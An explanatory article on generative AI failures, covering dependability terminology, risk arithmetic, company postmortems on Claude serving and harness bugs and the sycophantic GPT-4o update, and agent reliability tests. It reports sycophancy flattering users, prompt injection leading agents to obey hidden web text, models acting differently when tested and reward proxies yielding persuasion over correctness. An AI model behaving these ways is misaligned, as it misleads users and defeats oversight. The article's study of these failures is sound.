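# Safety of generative AI when systems fail: testing, simulation, monitoring and limiting harm

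## What counts as a failure and what safety means when one occurs

The safety of generative AI when systems fail is the part of AI safety that deals with unintended harm. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other content, and a growing number of systems also act, by sending messages, running programs or changing records. Harm can occur when an update changes a system's behaviour, when the software that serves the system corrupts its output, or when the system deletes the wrong data during an ordinary task. Most of the terms that engineers in older fields use for such accidents also apply to generative AI, though a few fit less well.

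### Models, systems and agents

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new material resembling them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far and adding it. After this initial training, developers train the model further by rewarding the kinds of output they want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that even developers often cannot anticipate how a model will fail. One reason is that nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows.

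People usually use a model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with software, instructions, data and tools. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools. The software around its model, called the harness, supplies instructions and memory and passes the model's requests to the tools. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. If a chatbot displays a mistaken command to delete a folder, a person can decline to run it, but an agent's harness may run the same command immediately.

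### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "failure", "error" and "fault" mean nearly the same thing, but dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a failure is an event in which the service the system delivers departs from that function. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

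*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example of the chain from fault to error to failure. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Suppose the old procedure was still in the document store because nobody had marked it as withdrawn. That omission is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months until a technician asks about the one machine the procedure covers. The search software then places the old text in the model's input. The system's internal state is now wrong, which is the error, but a check on the document's date could still catch it before it affects anyone outside the system. The failure occurs when the assistant displays the old procedure as the valid one.

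Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one system as a fault for any system that depends on it. The assistant's bad answer therefore becomes a fault in the repair shop, and the shop fails if the machine leaves with the wrong part. Pan and colleagues stress that a failure can occur without any single component appearing to have failed. Here, the search returned a real document and the model summarised it faithfully, so testing each part alone would have found no problem.

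It also matters whether a system gives any sign that it has failed. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A crash is easy to notice, but a language model usually writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the people best placed to limit the damage may not know there is any.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use means using a system to cause harm on purpose, as in fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions occur when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from widespread adoption, which can affect, for example, jobs or people's capacity to think for themselves. The failures discussed here are malfunctions, which Bengio and colleagues divide into reliability problems and loss of control,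 in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

Misuse and system failure can overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page acts on them against its user's wishes. The attacker is misusing the system, but Avižienis and colleagues observe that an external fault can usually do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault and often not a malicious one. An agent that obeys text on a malicious page may also obey a stray sentence on a harmless one, and limits on what it can delete will help in both cases.

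Malfunctions are also easy to overlook. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) note in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* that much research on public perceptions of AI risk assumes that the tools work. They gave 960 people in the United States scenarios, based on reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that began with the developer's choices about data, design or release, which roughly correspond to faults.

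### Border cases

Readers of a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the country's government found references to works that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a court. Pan and colleagues count this among recent AI failures, but the model may have run exactly as built. Language models invent plausible text when their training data lack the information they need. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such inventions confabulations and describes them as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed".

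An invented source in a report to a government is still a failure, because failure is judged by the system's function and not the model's design. Such a report is supposed to cite real sources, whereas an invented court ruling in a novel would be correct service. The most natural place to look for the fault is the decision to use a model that can invent sources for this purpose without checking its citations. Avižienis and colleagues class such decisions as deliberate faults without malice, which usually come from trade-offs over cost or performance and which people often recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong.

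Pan and colleagues hold that a correct answer is still a failure if the system reached it by unsound reasoning, and that a system behaves reliably when it declines to answer because it lacks support for one. The second claim seems right wherever a person is available to take over. Whether the first is right depends on what the system is for. If users receive only the answer, unsound reasoning behind a correct answer is an error worth fixing, but it has not become a failure. If an auditor or a doctor relies on the reasoning itself, that reasoning is part of the service, so a flaw in it is a failure even when the answer is correct.

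Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows a faulty specification and does something nobody intended, because they judge service against what people intended and not against their written description of it. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete duplicate customer records, and defines a duplicate as two records with the same name. If the agent deletes the record of one of two customers called Maria Garcia, it has followed the instruction but still failed, and the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable", since sometimes only the consequences reveal that nobody wanted the result. This is a bigger problem for generative AI than it was for the software of 2004, because the specification is now often a few sentences of ordinary language that leave most of the intended limits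 unsaid.

A failure can also occur when someone relies on a system outside its operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which its makers' claims hold. A hospital might tune a model to summarise adult patients' notes, and a doctor might then use it on a newborn's. Published classifications treat such cases differently. NIST's guidance suggests classing over-reliance on AI as human misuse. Bengio and colleagues discuss over-reliance as a systemic risk, but list failure on unfamiliar inputs as a malfunction. If misuse means intending harm, the term is unhelpful here, because the doctor intends none. It is more useful to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the use. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions in the description of a system's working environment as faults. By that standard, a summariser that accepts a newborn's notes without a warning is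 itself faulty, even if its manual rules out that use.

The hardest case is a model that pursues a goal nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them but did not get more answers right. Second, the training data may fit more than one goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

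The behaviour in both experiments counts as a malfunction because no one meant harm and it departed from the intended function. This holds even if the system was doing something competently, but that competence matters when choosing remedies. A worn part fails in the test rig much as it does on the road, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish tests from real use, and that some have behaved differently in the two. Good behaviour under test is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of failure than against a flaw in a document store.

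### Safety, reliability and capability

Capability is what a system can do, and how well, under particular conditions. Reliability is more demanding. The international standard that NIST quotes defines it as the ability to do what is required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A high average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) demonstrates capability. Pan and colleagues argue that such a score cannot establish reliability, because doing so also requires a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence that still applies to the current system.

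Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and list it separately from reliability, the continuity of correct service. A system can have either property without the other. The agent with the bad definition of a duplicate may consistently delete real customers, while a document assistant that stops whenever two sources conflict may be a daily nuisance but never hurt anyone. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. A system that never answers is very safe but useless, and they note that safety can conflict with availability, the readiness to provide service.

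Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and NIST's definition is much the same. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Let V be a violation, meaning a failure that breaches what the system is supposed to do or the limits it is supposed to respect, and let S be its severity. Then, for each task,

risk = P(V) × E[S | V],

where P(V) is the probability of a violation and E[S | V] is the average severity of the violations that occur.

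Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 2% of its tasks, and each mistake costs $5 of somebody's time to fix. Its risk is 0.02 × $5, or 10 cents a task. A second agent fails only once in 10,000 tasks, but each failure destroys records worth $50,000. Its risk is 0.0001 × $50,000, or $5 a task. The second agent fails 200 times less often but carries 50 times the risk, so a buyer who compared only failure rates would choose the wrong one. The second agent's developer might do better to keep backups than to try to lower the failure rate. If a backup cuts the loss to $500, the risk falls to 5 cents a task without any improvement in the model.

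The formula needs a probability of failure, which can be estimated only if somebody has recorded the exposure, such as the total number of tasks or tool calls. Pan and colleagues say such records are rare. Averages also don't show how failures cluster. If a hundred clinics use the same system, one fault can affect all of them in the same week and may overwhelm the people who have to respond, even if the expected harm per patient is modest. Some harms are also hard to price, and Avižienis and colleagues say the cost of a catastrophic failure may be "incommensurably" higher than the benefit of correct service. Engineers therefore usually sort failures into severity levels and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, so that no number of small savings can offset a death.

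### Where the demand for testing and an off switch came from

The principle that developers should test AI systems, monitor them in use and be able to turn them off predates today's generative AI. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for military AI in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Secretary of Defense, recommended five in October 2019. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists two that concern failure. "Reliable" AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing and assurance "within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles". Engineers design "governable" capabilities to fulfil their intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

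Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence*, proposed applying these principles to generative AI in healthcare, partly because many hospitals may use the same system, so an error that endangers one patient can endanger patients elsewhere. They asked for explicit guidelines on monitoring for errors, deactivation and repair, and added that staff should ideally be able to switch the system off without disrupting ordinary care. This last condition, which the military text lacks, is a real improvement because staff will be afraid to switch off a system that their clinic cannot work without.

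The "reliable" principle transfers less easily. It assumes well-defined uses, but general-purpose models are appealing because people can use them in ways nobody listed. Oniani and colleagues therefore require a defined clinical use for each model, which is sensible in a hospital but hard to imagine for a public chatbot. They leave enforcement out of their proposal.

NIST's general framework of 2023, a voluntary guide that the agency is now revising, lists "safe" and "valid and reliable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its suggestions for measuring safety, in the version on the third-party site myctrl.tools, are more practical than the principles of 2020. They include running simulations before any test in production, repeating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and monitoring performance in real time. The framework also suggests that developers document the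 range of conditions under which tests have shown the system to "fail safely", which assumes that the system will fail.

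## Failures introduced by updates to models and software

Many failures begin with a change to a system that was working. Companies that run generative AI services change them constantly, so a person who sends the same request on two different days may be using different software, instructions or models. An update can introduce a failure in the serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers and delivers its output, in the harness, or in the training that sets the model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published postmortems (accounts of what caused an incident) that together cover all three kinds of failure.

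### Serving software: three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

At each position in its answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The serving software then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Before choosing, the software usually discards unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, it ranks the tokens from most to least likely and keeps those at the top of the list until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

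Suppose an answer has reached "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "a" 1.5%, "the" 1% and all other tokens 0.5% combined. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the three most likely tokens and will almost always write "Paris". If a bug removes "Paris" from the list, the software picks "a" or "the" instead, and the rest of the answer continues from that unlikely word. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a software bug can make a well-trained model give bad answers.

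Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in this layer. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimised code. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own services or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began to be misrouted to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave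 worse answers to short requests, or how much worse the answers were.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect that many people because programmers send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a one-in-three chance of at least one misrouted request, since 1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33. The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky". Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it had reached every platform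 by 18 September.

The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected the Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers finished rolling the change back. In its first notice about Opus 4.1, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic warned of malformed responses and trouble with tool calls over 56.5 hours.

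The compiler bug was harder to understand. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. In the 16-bit format, 0.4006 and 0.4010 round to the same value, but in the 32-bit format they remain distinct. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, which could cause the most likely token to be dropped.

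On August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers deployed new code that fixed the rounding problem. They also removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token. In dependability engineering terms, the bug was a dormant fault, and repairing a different fault activated it.

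The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the problem in Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code too. They then switched to an exact version of top-k, which was slightly less efficient.

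Before these failures, Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers tried changes by hand, and a small "canary" group received each change first. The evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Their scores were also noisy, and it takes a large sample to distinguish a fault affecting a few percent of requests from random variation. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

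The company promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. It also added tests for unexpected characters. Its most useful promise was probably to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, because testing a correctly configured server can't detect that real requests are going to a different one.

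### The harness: Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again the following spring, but this time the serving software was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributed the problems to three changes to the harness. The changes also affected Cowork, a related product for office tasks, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, had told users on the forum Hacker News about an earlier harness fault that year, which was introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January.

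In the earliest of the three changes, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Longer reasoning usually improves the answer but takes more time and more tokens. Anthropic lowered the default because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much less delay on most tasks, and the company judged the loss worth accepting.

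Many users disagreed. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on the default. One programmer told Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, on Hacker News that he learned of the change only when the quality of his output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work as a result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or in the desktop version of Claude. Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

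The caching bug was an ordinary programming mistake with unusual effects. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time, including its earlier reasoning. To avoid reprocessing the same text, the server caches a processed copy and deletes it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic's engineers reasoned that when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole conversation again, and that they could reduce the processing by removing the old reasoning only once, when the person returned.

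Once a session had been idle for an hour, the code Anthropic released on 26 March deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, instead of just once. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was deleted. The record of the agent's edits and commands remained, but not the reasons for them. An agent that had decided to leave a file alone because another program depended on it might edit the file a few turns later, because nothing in its input explained the earlier decision. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also meant that the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

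This change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, automated verification, and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce: an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers, and a new way of displaying reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

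Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) objected that he had 11 open at the time and probably spent more time in them than in new sessions. If many programmers work as he does, the tests did not cover a normal way of using the product.

The last of the three changes was a line that engineers added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before every conversation. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write at length, so the line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on 16 April.

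Engineers investigating the complaints then ran ablations, in which they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the difference, using a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers removed the limit on 20 April. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give a margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is plausible because the company had already observed that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

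Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public uses. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence would go out gradually, after a waiting period. The company also planned to improve its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the faulty caching code and the code it depended on, it found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. This test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, so it is only weak evidence that the reviewer would catch others.

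Anthropic has since come to rely more on this kind of review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on how risky a change is. The process is meant to reduce the time spent on manual review without causing more incidents. But the risk of a change is hard to judge beforehand. The caching change, for example, was meant only to make old sessions cheaper to resume.

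### Training: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

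OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. One signal might rate whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. In the simplest version, the total reward for a response x is a weighted sum,

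R(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x),

where each r is the rating from one signal and each w is the weight that developers give it.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose a model's existing training signals score a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one. Developers test two new signals, each useful in other ways, but each scoring the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either signal leaves the candid answer 1 point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

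OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

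OpenAI released the update even though some of the experienced staff who tested it had said that it felt slightly off. Before a release, the company scored each candidate model on fixed sets of test questions and ran safety evaluations, which focused on malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, a step known inside the company as a "vibe check". The evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score to support the staff's impression when it decided to release the update.

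*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, largely confirmed this account but made the warning sound clearer. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to the new version each day, which counted in its favour. Such a test measures what people like over a few days, so it could not have warned OpenAI about sycophancy, which appeals to users.

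By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. However, the restored version had a similar flaw. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included it when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In the caching case, engineers could repair one piece of code and leave the rest alone, but a trained model's abilities and conversational style are in the same weights, so a rollback reverts both.

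It is hard to establish how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases extended beyond the few days when the April version was in use, and some of the troubling conversations began earlier. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no good way to count such harm.

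OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to announce even small updates, and it planned to let volunteers try some versions before release. Most importantly, it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This addresses what Willison (2025) identified as the biggest mistake, which was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over testers' impressions. The promise will be difficult to keep under commercial pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

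### How the incidents compare

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September 2025 | 3 to 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
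| Length instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April 2025 | 5 |

The GPT-4o update reached all users at once and caused the same obvious symptom for all of them, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Anthropic's misrouting of requests, which at first affected fewer than 1% of them, lasted a month. A fault that affects only some users produces contradictory reports, and Anthropic's faults also overlapped. Users on different models and platforms reported different symptoms, which together looked like random variation.

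Anthropic's faults overlapped, but each could do harm alone, so engineers could find and fix them one by one. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the combination of changes appears to have been the fault, so testing each change separately would not have revealed it. The remedy is to evaluate the finished model for the behaviour in question, which requires someone to have thought of that behaviour beforehand. Sycophancy was already a known problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

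Users noticed most of these problems before the companies confirmed them, but their complaints are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* recalls similar complaints about Claude in August 2024 and about GPT-4 in 2023, which many people put down to fading excitement. In summer 2025, some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power, while others blamed the complainers' own long conversations and growing codebases. Still, Anthropic's status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), credited detailed user reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

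The most thorough complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading widely before changing code to editing almost immediately, and that its reasoning had become shorter. Cherny replied that part of this was an illusion, because a display change had hidden the reasoning from the logs without shortening it. He also named a 9 February change that let the model vary how long it reasoned. Laurenzo dated the decline from late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem, so those changes may not fully explain it.

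All of these reports warrant some caution because they are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect the servers or internal test results behind them. InfoQ mentions a user who found the length instruction still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. It also mentions users who complained that Claude Code was passing work to a cheaper model more often than they expected, which the postmortem does not discuss.

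Critics also thought Anthropic had been slow to respond. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that the company's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem was a constructive step but had come about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic denied lacking transparency and pointed to the technical causes it had documented.

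Many users suspected that the real cause was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it has repeatedly said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That statement is hard to accept without qualification, because the company lowered the effort setting after its own evaluations had shown a small loss of quality. All three harness changes were meant to save time or tokens. Such changes need the same testing as changes meant to alter behaviour, because they can alter it just as much.

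Complaints can reveal a fault only if somebody is reading the output. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a programmer working interactively can see a drop in quality and adjust, but in an automated pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

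## Testing agents with repeated runs, rewording and injected faults

An agent in an automated pipeline can take hundreds of steps before anyone reads its output, so developers need to find out beforehand how it fails. The usual test runs each task in a benchmark once and reports the share that the agent completed. Suppose two agents both score 80% on 100 tasks. One fails the same 20 tasks every time, while the other has an 80% chance of completing each task, so its failures change from run to run. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give to a person, but the second agent's owner can't predict which tasks will fail. The score also ignores how serious each failure is, so a misnamed folder counts the same as a deleted database.

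Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measurements under four headings, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. The Princeton researchers call all four "reliability", while older engineering usage is narrower and treats safety as a separate property.

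Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench ("tau-bench"). The 165 questions they took from GAIA are easy for people but require several steps, such as searching the web, running code and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a second model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final booking records with the correct ones. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is rightly confident is marked down for overconfidence as well as for failure.

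### Repeated runs

Each model attempted every task five times. Let pₜ be the share of successful runs on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)².

Consistency is (2 × success rate − 1)², averaged over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed or one does, and 0.04 if three or two succeed. The erratic agent, with an 80% chance of success on every task, has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while the steady agent scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the number is useful only alongside the success rate.

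Five runs make agents look more consistent than they are, because an erratic agent will sometimes succeed five times by luck. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, its expected consistency score after K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, an agent with p = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.49, compared with 0.36 if the number of runs were unlimited. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. Using five runs also shrinks every expected difference between models by a fifth.

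A more intuitive figure is the chance of succeeding k times in a row, written pass^k. For the erratic agent and five runs, it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Another figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It makes the same agent look much better, at 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Pass@k suits work that a program can check and repeat, such as code with good tests. An airline cannot issue five refunds and keep the best one, so the 33% is the relevant number for actions of that kind. Pan and colleagues list reporting the chance of success on all k runs among the remedies for misleading averages.

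Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but the runs still differed. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and one changed token early in a task can lead an agent to take different steps afterwards. Agents in ordinary use often run at a higher temperature, so the results may overstate how consistent agents are in practice.

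Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result. One measure compares the mix of actions in two runs. Another compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. If an agent searches, reads and books in one run, and reads, searches and books in the next, the mix is identical but the order differs by 2/3 (two substitutions in a list of three actions). A third measure compares how much time and money the agent uses from run to run.

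Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Across runs, they chose similar actions but in different orders, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Weaker models may also score well partly because they fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent.

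### Rewording the request

Users phrase the same request in many ways, and an agent should handle every wording equally well. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. They used the GPT-4o model to write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

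One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version ends with "latest census pls". Another mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The procedure removed stray formatting and very short versions, but Rabanser and colleagues describe no check that the rewordings kept the original meaning, so some of the measured effect may come from tasks that became easier or harder.

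Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The difference makes sense because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, however the customer words the request. A research agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different search and build each later step on the results.

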